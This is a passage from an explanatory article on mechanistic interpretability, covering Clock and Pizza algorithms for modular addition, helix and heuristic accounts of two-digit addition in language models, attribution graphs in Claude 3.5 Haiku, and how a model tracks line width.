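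The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it took around 10,000 passes to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Memorised answers don't help with unseen pairs, so by then the network must have had some method of adding.

### The Clock algorithm

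Nanda and colleagues identified a method, later named the Clock, that represents numbers as angles. On a clock face, 10 o'clock is at 300° and three hours are 90°. Adding them gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Wrapping around requires no extra step because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged.

For 113 numbers, the smallest step around a circle is 360°/113, or about 3.19°. The network uses several circles with different step sizes. On the circle with frequency k, each number is k of the smallest steps past the one before it, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. At frequency 14, ignoring full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. These angles add up to 312.2°, which is the angle of 7.

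The network stores each angle as a point on a circle, so it has to add angles through their sines and cosines:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
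4. The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

Step 3 needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input by another. Two of the attention heads do some of this multiplication, each at one frequency. The share of attention each head gives to a varies with the angles of a and b, and the head multiplies the values it copies by that share. The MLP layer does the rest of the multiplication, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how.

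Every cosine in the sum equals 1 at the right answer, but a single frequency barely distinguishes it from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 is rotated by 14 × 8 = 112 steps, each 1/113 of a circle, which is one step short of a full turn. Its cosine is therefore cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, only 0.0015 below the right answer's. Because 113 is prime, each of the other frequencies also gives some wrong answer a cosine this high, but that answer is off by a different amount.

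The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives their cosines, with equal weights for simplicity.

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 rules out the answer that is off by 8 but hardly affects the one that is off by 16, which is the closest rival when all five cosines are added. The gap between the right answer and that rival is about 2.41, roughly 1,560 times the gap with a single cosine. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as its closest rival, the network needs a gap of about 6.9. It would have to multiply a single cosine by about 4,500 to reach that gap, but the sum of five by less than 3. Training penalised large weights, so it favoured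 using five cosines.

### How much the formula explains

Fourier analysis rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. A sequence of 113 values generally needs all 56 distinct frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found only six of noticeable size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. They also approximated 433 of the 512 neurons well with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The weights from neurons to scores had ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

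A sum of five cosines with fitted weights explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. The researchers then changed the network and measured its test loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
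| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and scores | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions between neurons and scores | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is unusually strong evidence, since the five frequencies are both necessary and sufficient for good performance. The formula outperforms the network, so the 5% of variance it leaves out does not help the network add. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed. As with the codewords of the fifty-neuron network,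 the particular values have to be found separately for each network.

When Nanda and colleagues kept only the formula's five frequencies in the scores of partly trained versions, the loss began to fall well before the full network's test loss did. The network had built most of the mechanism by about 9,400 passes, while memorised answers still hid its effect on test loss.

### The Pizza algorithm

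Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition mod 59. In one version they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally. The attention layer could then no longer multiply, and the neurons received only the average of the two points on each circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

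This average is the midpoint between the two points. It lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line is half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. The neurons then have to double the angle. They can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting score at each frequency is

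|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is a weakness because it makes pairs of opposite inputs indistinguishable on a single circle. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network needs other circles to distinguish such pairs. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the answers right with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4% with three.

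Zhong and colleagues used several tests to distinguish the algorithms. In the Pizza, a small change to the vector for a affects the scores the same way as an identical change to the vector for b, because the scores depend only on the average of the two vectors. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99% and one with ordinary attention scored 33%. A second test measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. This ratio should be low for the Pizza, and it was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

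They also compared the two formulas directly. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The comparison is more informative than either figure alone, because each algorithm's terms explain 81% of the variance in perfect output from the other in artificial data described in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026).

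As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched later. Some networks fell between the two and may have used both algorithms. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict criterion for circular embeddings, so neither algorithm necessarily describes most of them.

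### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues had run the network on every input and confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but this did not show how hundreds of neurons produce that result together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this step in fixed-attention networks.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a phase φ, an angle that determines which sums activate it most. Its output weights follow a wave with twice that phase. Leaving aside the factor for the distance between the inputs, it adds ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) to the score for c. The phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread around the circle. If there were infinitely many, evenly spread, their sum would become an integral with an exact value:

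∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle, whose position is the neuron's phase and whose height is its contribution. The table illustrates this with five neurons. It takes a = b = 0, so the right answer is 0, and compares this with a wrong answer a quarter-turn away on the circle.

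| Phase | Activation | Contribution to the right answer | Contribution to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 72° | 0.31 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Sum | | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the sums by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives 0.63 and 0, close to the exact values of 0.67 and 0. Two of the three active neurons count against the right answer, so looking at their effects individually would be misleading. But all five neurons follow the same formula and differ only in phase, so understanding one is enough to understand the others.

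In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, neighbouring phases were about 3° apart, and the sum differed from the integral by 3–5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper limits on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. These limits were much looser, at 48–70%, because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and does not account for errors that cancel. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the measured error was below 10%. The median proved limit for these frequencies was 40%, compared with 85% for a proof that did not use the integral. The formula therefore describes these networks well, but the proofs guarantee only part of that accuracy.

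The phases also don't need careful arrangement. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as their number grows. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a majority vote in which the neurons' individual errors mostly cancel. In their idealised version, which squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, the scores peak at the correct answer, a + b, but two errors remain as half-size peaks at 2a and 2b. For example, 3 + 5 also produces some support for 6 and 10.

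He and colleagues also tested which property of ReLU matters. They trained a network on addition mod 23, then replaced its ReLUs with other functions. The network still got every answer right with absolute values or squares, but its accuracy fell to chance, about 4%, with cubes or with no nonlinear function. The network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the Pizza account predicts.

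The integral leads to Pizza scores, but Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's actual scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. This happened because most neurons also had a weaker component at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when the inputs are opposite each other, where the Pizza's factor falls to zero. The combined scores therefore depend much less on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they mattered little. Their single-circle test left them out, which probably explains why the Pizza formula fitted so much better there.

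### A common template

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these solutions approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, any whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only one that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

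Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way. Each frequency instead sorts the numbers into approximate groups whose members lie close together on its circle. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8 and 16 are neighbours. At frequency 35, 0 and 16 are still close, but 8 is almost opposite them. Each neuron is active for one group or a combination of groups, and only the right answer fits the groups at every frequency.

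McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to clearly separate the answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at the same rate, whether their attention was fixed, ordinary or absent. When the modulus was 66, networks were also more likely to use frequencies that divide 66, which make the groups exact.

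Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They learn every available frequency, as the mod-23 network of He and colleagues did. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, or how many neurons each frequency requires. Their template correctly predicts how many frequencies most networks use. But it is general enough to include both Clock and Pizza, so it does not predict which pairs of inputs will be difficult for a particular network.

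### Why researchers disagreed

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the Clock does not arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the inputs to all neurons sharing a frequency. With both fixed and ordinary attention, these inputs formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Neither of the two earlier tests, for equal effects and for dependence on a − b, always separated the two designs.

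The two designs were still not identical. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks already responded to a + b directly, and the equal-effects test gave clearly different results for the two designs on average. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also reports networks whose outputs closely resemble the Clock's, with ratios between 0.976 and 0.990 on the test that gave 0.17 for a Pizza. These findings are compatible because the disc describes the neurons' inputs, while the ratio describes the final scores. Yip and colleagues had already found a network with Pizza-like steps and Clock-like scores.

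Much of the dispute was therefore about what makes two algorithms the same. Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by its pattern of scores, not by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classified networks by the geometry of the neurons' inputs, and McCracken and colleagues by an abstract template. All the networks add correctly, so accuracy could not settle the question. The algorithms' names suggested that each network used only one method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which discusses similar number circles in a language model, warns that a single label can hide "an interacting plurality" of mechanisms.

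Other disagreements went beyond definitions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Clock to other mathematical groups, including permutations, the ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers then trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found that the networks sorted permutations into exact groups instead. The periodic patterns in a network's weights were evidence for one mechanism but did not rule out another.

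## Two-digit addition in language models

The network that added modulo 113 did nothing else, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. It answers "36 + 59 =" by continuing the text, as it would any other. Between late 2024 and March 2025, three research groups explained how such models add, in seemingly different ways. One explanation involves thousands of neurons that each follow a rule of thumb, another a trigonometric method like the Clock, and the third parallel paths for the rough size and the last digit of the answer. Work from 2026 suggests that these explanations largely describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. But none of them provides a formula that can replace the model's computation and work as well, like the one Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition.

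### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They gave it bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four arithmetic operations. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number below 1,000, so it must produce the answer, 158, in one step rather than digit by digit.

They looked for the circuit by activation patching, copying the output of one MLP layer or attention head at a time from the model's run on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" into its run on another, such as "226 − 68 =". Few attention heads mattered; six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. The most general of these heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. The circuit's faithfulness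 averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

This measure is more lenient than accuracy because it divides the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.95 before rescaling, even though the model gets the problem wrong.

Most neurons in the later MLP layers were unnecessary, since faithfulness stayed high with only 200 per layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 across 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted these neurons' activations for every pair of numbers and checked which answers each neuron's output favoured. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

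This neuron cannot single out 158, but other rules narrow the range. The table adds three rules of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues found. For simplicity, it gives every rule a boost of 1.

| Rule | 158 | 157 | 154 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
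| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, though every wrong answer fits some of them. A lead of 1 point would make 158 only about 2.7 times as probable as each of its closest rivals, so the model needs many such neurons or stronger boosts. Some neurons help indirectly. One in layer 16 responds when the second number ends in 8, as 68 does, but the numbers its output favours most, such as 369 and 271, are unrelated to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues think neurons of this kind supply information to later layers.

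An automated test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one named pattern. It counted a match when at least 60% of the problems that activated a neuron most strongly fitted the pattern, so a neuron labelled "150 to 180" may also respond strongly to many other results. The ablations are better evidence that the patterns matter. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted their pattern by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. The remaining types could often still produce the right answer. Removing neurons of several types that all matched a given problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that did not match it.

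The same account may explain the model's mistakes as cases where the relevant rules were present but boosted the right answer too little. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

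In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, they found components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another that grows steadily from 0 to 99. They added a period of 100, partly because we count in tens, and modelled the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100].

The brackets contain nine values, and the matrix C maps each to its own direction in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle traces a helix. Here four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix, which is an example of a feature manifold.

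Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle, as in the Clock. The table shows this for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles, minus full turns | Angle of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

The circle with period 100 gives every two-digit number its own angle, but 95 is only 3.6° from 94 and 96. As in the modular-addition network, other circles separate neighboring numbers more widely. On the circle with period 2, 95 is 180° from both 94 and 96.

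Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses this structure. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, patched in the helix's approximation of the original number, and measured how much this raised the right answer's score. The table compares the helix with the original activation, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and a polynomial. Each figure is the best result at any layer.

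| Task | Original activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the original effect. The four circles without the line score 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which suggests that the formula doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

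The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and solving x − a = 0. The last result is the most surprising, because the answer is just a. Even when the model only has to repeat a number, it apparently uses information that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
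2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19–27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

At some layers, the nine-value helix for a + b approximated the activations at the final position better than 27 principal components did. The model could still solve 80% of the problems when the researchers kept about 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, and set all others to their averages. They modelled the input to each of the kept neurons, before the nonlinear function, as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. With these formulas in place of the real inputs, the neurons kept about three quarters of their performance. In the modular-addition network, by contrast, replacing the neurons with formulas had barely reduced performance.

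Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how step 3 works. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the Clock requires, but their evidence is mainly about the representations before and after this step. The Pizza algorithm also turns the angles of two numbers into the angle of their sum, so this evidence does not show that the model uses the Clock in particular. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

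### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's researchers approached addition with a general method for tracing a single output back through a model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the result an attribution graph. Building one takes six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average.
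2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, add an error term that makes up the difference.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
4. Draw an arrow for each contribution. Its size is the activation of the source times the weight of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give 0.6.
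5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

The tests are essential because the error terms guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt, whether or not the graph contains the right mechanism.

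### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Addition suits this method because researchers can run all 10,000 two-digit sums and see exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths. In the path for last digits, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths handle size at different levels of precision. For example, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 contributes to a feature for a sum near 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and features for sums ending in 95 combine the two kinds of information.

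The feature for "6 plus 9" acts like an entry in an addition table, so Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup table feature. They show that an intermediate step of this kind is necessary. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is the sum of an amount that depends on the first number and an amount that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly. A later feature can detect this sum by combining several lookup table features.

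The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Doing this to the "ends in 6" features suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But doing the same to the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiments support the separation into paths better than they support this explanation of the wrong answers.

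In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum alone. That mechanism does include looking up 6 + 9, but it combines the last digit with a rough total instead of carrying the 1 as the model described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process during training.

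The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. In the code `(4 + 5) * 3`, features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9, but they also help other features use the 9 in the multiplication.

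### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is one of the largest gaps, because a graph takes the attention patterns as given. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the most important step, in which an induction head finds it.

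Error terms can also hide the computation that researchers want to understand. For a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. For example, features for familiar names suppress Claude's features for being unable to answer.

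Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Many features are also narrower than the concepts people would use to explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Grouping related features by hand makes the graph readable, but it probably loses information and makes it harder to compare one prompt with another.

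The transcoder may imitate a layer's output by a different method from the one the layer uses. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder, without error terms, gave the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. When researchers changed features in the original model and in the version with error terms, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

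Feature labels are another source of error. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features using only examples of text. They thought the "6 plus 9" feature was a general "sum ends in 5" feature until they plotted it for all 10,000 sums. For most behaviours, there is no complete set of inputs to check the labels against.

### One mechanism at several levels

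Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain why their accounts differ. Much of the difference comes from where they looked. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave that repeats every 10 numbers and peaks at 1 for sums ending in 5. The input is about 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for all others. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.81 would then be active only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic for the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a neuron that reads the helix.

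In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified a small subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream that holds the sum when the model adds two numbers. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, that write mainly to this subspace. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

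The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron is active for a recognisable pattern of sums, much like a heuristic, and adds a vector in the plane of its group's circle. The vectors within a group combine to point to the angle of the answer. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. When the researchers removed only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected without the circle that separates odd sums from even ones.

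Feucht and colleagues removed neurons in only one layer. Later layers still have to turn the sum into an answer, and they may need many more neurons to do so. These 28 neurons therefore do not make the 3,200 found by Nikankin and colleagues redundant.

Llama's neurons might also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. In problems about months, weekdays and hours, each sum responded to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons, so these neurons could multiply information about the two numbers. In ordinary addition, however, both sums in every neuron responded to both numbers. GPT-J's neurons compute only one weighted sum each, so GPT-J would need another way to multiply.

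The calendar problems also show how general the mechanism is. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. It had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. When the researchers copied the subspace holding the sum from a calendar problem into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The answers that were 100 too high make sense because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

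The accounts agree only partly. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron for multiples of 8, which does not match any of the helix's periods. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, which waves do not describe well. They also found that the rules build on one another, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics". Feucht and colleagues have shown the connection between neurons and circles in only one model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number representations are common across language models, but that the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser affect whether a linear readout can separate numbers by their remainders.

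The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics they found in models with a method that would work reliably for any numbers. Adding angles is a general rule, but a noisy version of it also makes mistakes, so imperfect accuracy does not settle whether a model adds angles.

### The same sums in words and code

These experiments mostly used bare sums. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for a problem written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. In Llama 3 8B, taking the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer for each format gave enough shared neurons to recover nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction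 when the other neurons in the later layers were set to their averages.

They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors when they drew on about 50 top neurons per layer. For multiplication, it corrected 80–85% of errors. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

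Naganna and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from different activations in the same circuit, not from different circuits. The experiment shows that the later layers can use these activations whatever the format. But it is weaker evidence about where the errors begin, because the copied neurons are in the layers where the answer forms, and their activations may already contain most of it. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for example when the model identified the numbers to add.

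The neurons' roles are also less consistent than their locations. Only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition fitted exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Requiring an exact match is strict because a neuron can fit several types at once. The sets of types for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average.

### Longer numbers and carrying

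All the models in these studies have a single token for each number in the tested range, so none had to pass a carry from one output token to the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it must need additional steps. Long sums also require carrying between tokens. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Wen and colleagues traced errors in sums of about ten digits to noise in an internal carry signal. If the signal drifts across the boundary between two digits, the answer is off by one.

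A model can also learn to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on suitably formatted multiplication problems, that represents the incoming carry at each step. According to the paper, this is compatible with the heuristics in large models because their training data did not require them to carry systematically.

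## Breaking lines of text at the right width

Texts such as old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a language model continuing one has to judge whether the next word still fits on the line. An addition problem gives the model the numbers to add, but here the model has to work out the character counts itself, because it receives only tokens, which don't explicitly include their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this judgement. It found that most of the steps can be described either as interactions among many sparse features or as movements of a few curves, and that the second description is much shorter.

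### Tin fits, aluminum does not

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters, including the space before it. That would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new one. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

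The model therefore needs the number of characters so far in the line, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of a word it has not yet written. The prompt does not include the width. Each earlier line only sets limits on it, since the line's last word fitted and the next one did not. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

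### The count as a curve

Each token's initial vector reflects the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the resulting activations fitted to predict this count, explains 98.5% of the variance in the true count.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count as one number along one direction. Like the number helix in arithmetic, the curve is a feature manifold.

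Six dimensions are a compromise. Suppose each count needs its own vector, and no vector may be longer than 1. Giving every count a perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line from −1 to 1 takes only one, but leaves neighbouring counts 0.013 apart, so a little noise would confuse them. On a circle, each count is 2.4° further round than the one before, and neighbours are 0.042 apart. Three circles that turn at different speeds use six dimensions. With θ = 2.4° × n, count n has the vector

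v(n) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √3.

These vectors still have length 1, but neighbours are now 0.143 apart, more than ten times as far as on the line. The table gives the dot product of the vectors for two counts, which is 1 if the vectors are identical.

| Characters apart | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle, two dimensions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
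| Three circles, six dimensions | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

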